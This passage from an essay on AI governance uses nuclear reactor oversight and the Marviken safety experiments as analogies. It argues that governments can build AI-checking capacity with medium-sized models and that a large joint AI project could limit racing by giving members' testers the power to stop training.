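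The evidence on oversight is less favourable to the optimists. France and South Korea built more reactors than Canada but had weaker oversight for many years, because the builders, the buyer and the ministry were too close. Canada had a separate regulator before it had a nuclear power station. Building reactors gave all three countries people who understood them, but this expertise made reactors safer only where some of those people worked for an organisation that could refuse approval.

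A country can also learn how to check a product without having built a successful one. From 1972 to 1985, international teams ran full-scale safety experiments at the abandoned Marviken reactor, which never held any fuel (Hampshire, 2025, *Marviken*). They simulated burst pipes, measured how the containment building responded, and studied how material from an overheated core would spread. The results helped make boiling-water reactors around the world safer.

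A government that mainly wants to check AI can do much the same with medium-sized models, which add little to the pressure on the leaders. The national models that South Korea and Switzerland have built so far are also too far behind to make anyone move faster. The worry about racing applies much more to a project on the scale of Leicht's, which would aim to put its members alongside the American companies. The members could reduce that danger by giving one another's testers a place inside the project from the first training run and the power to stop it, terms that no foreign government has obtained from an American company.
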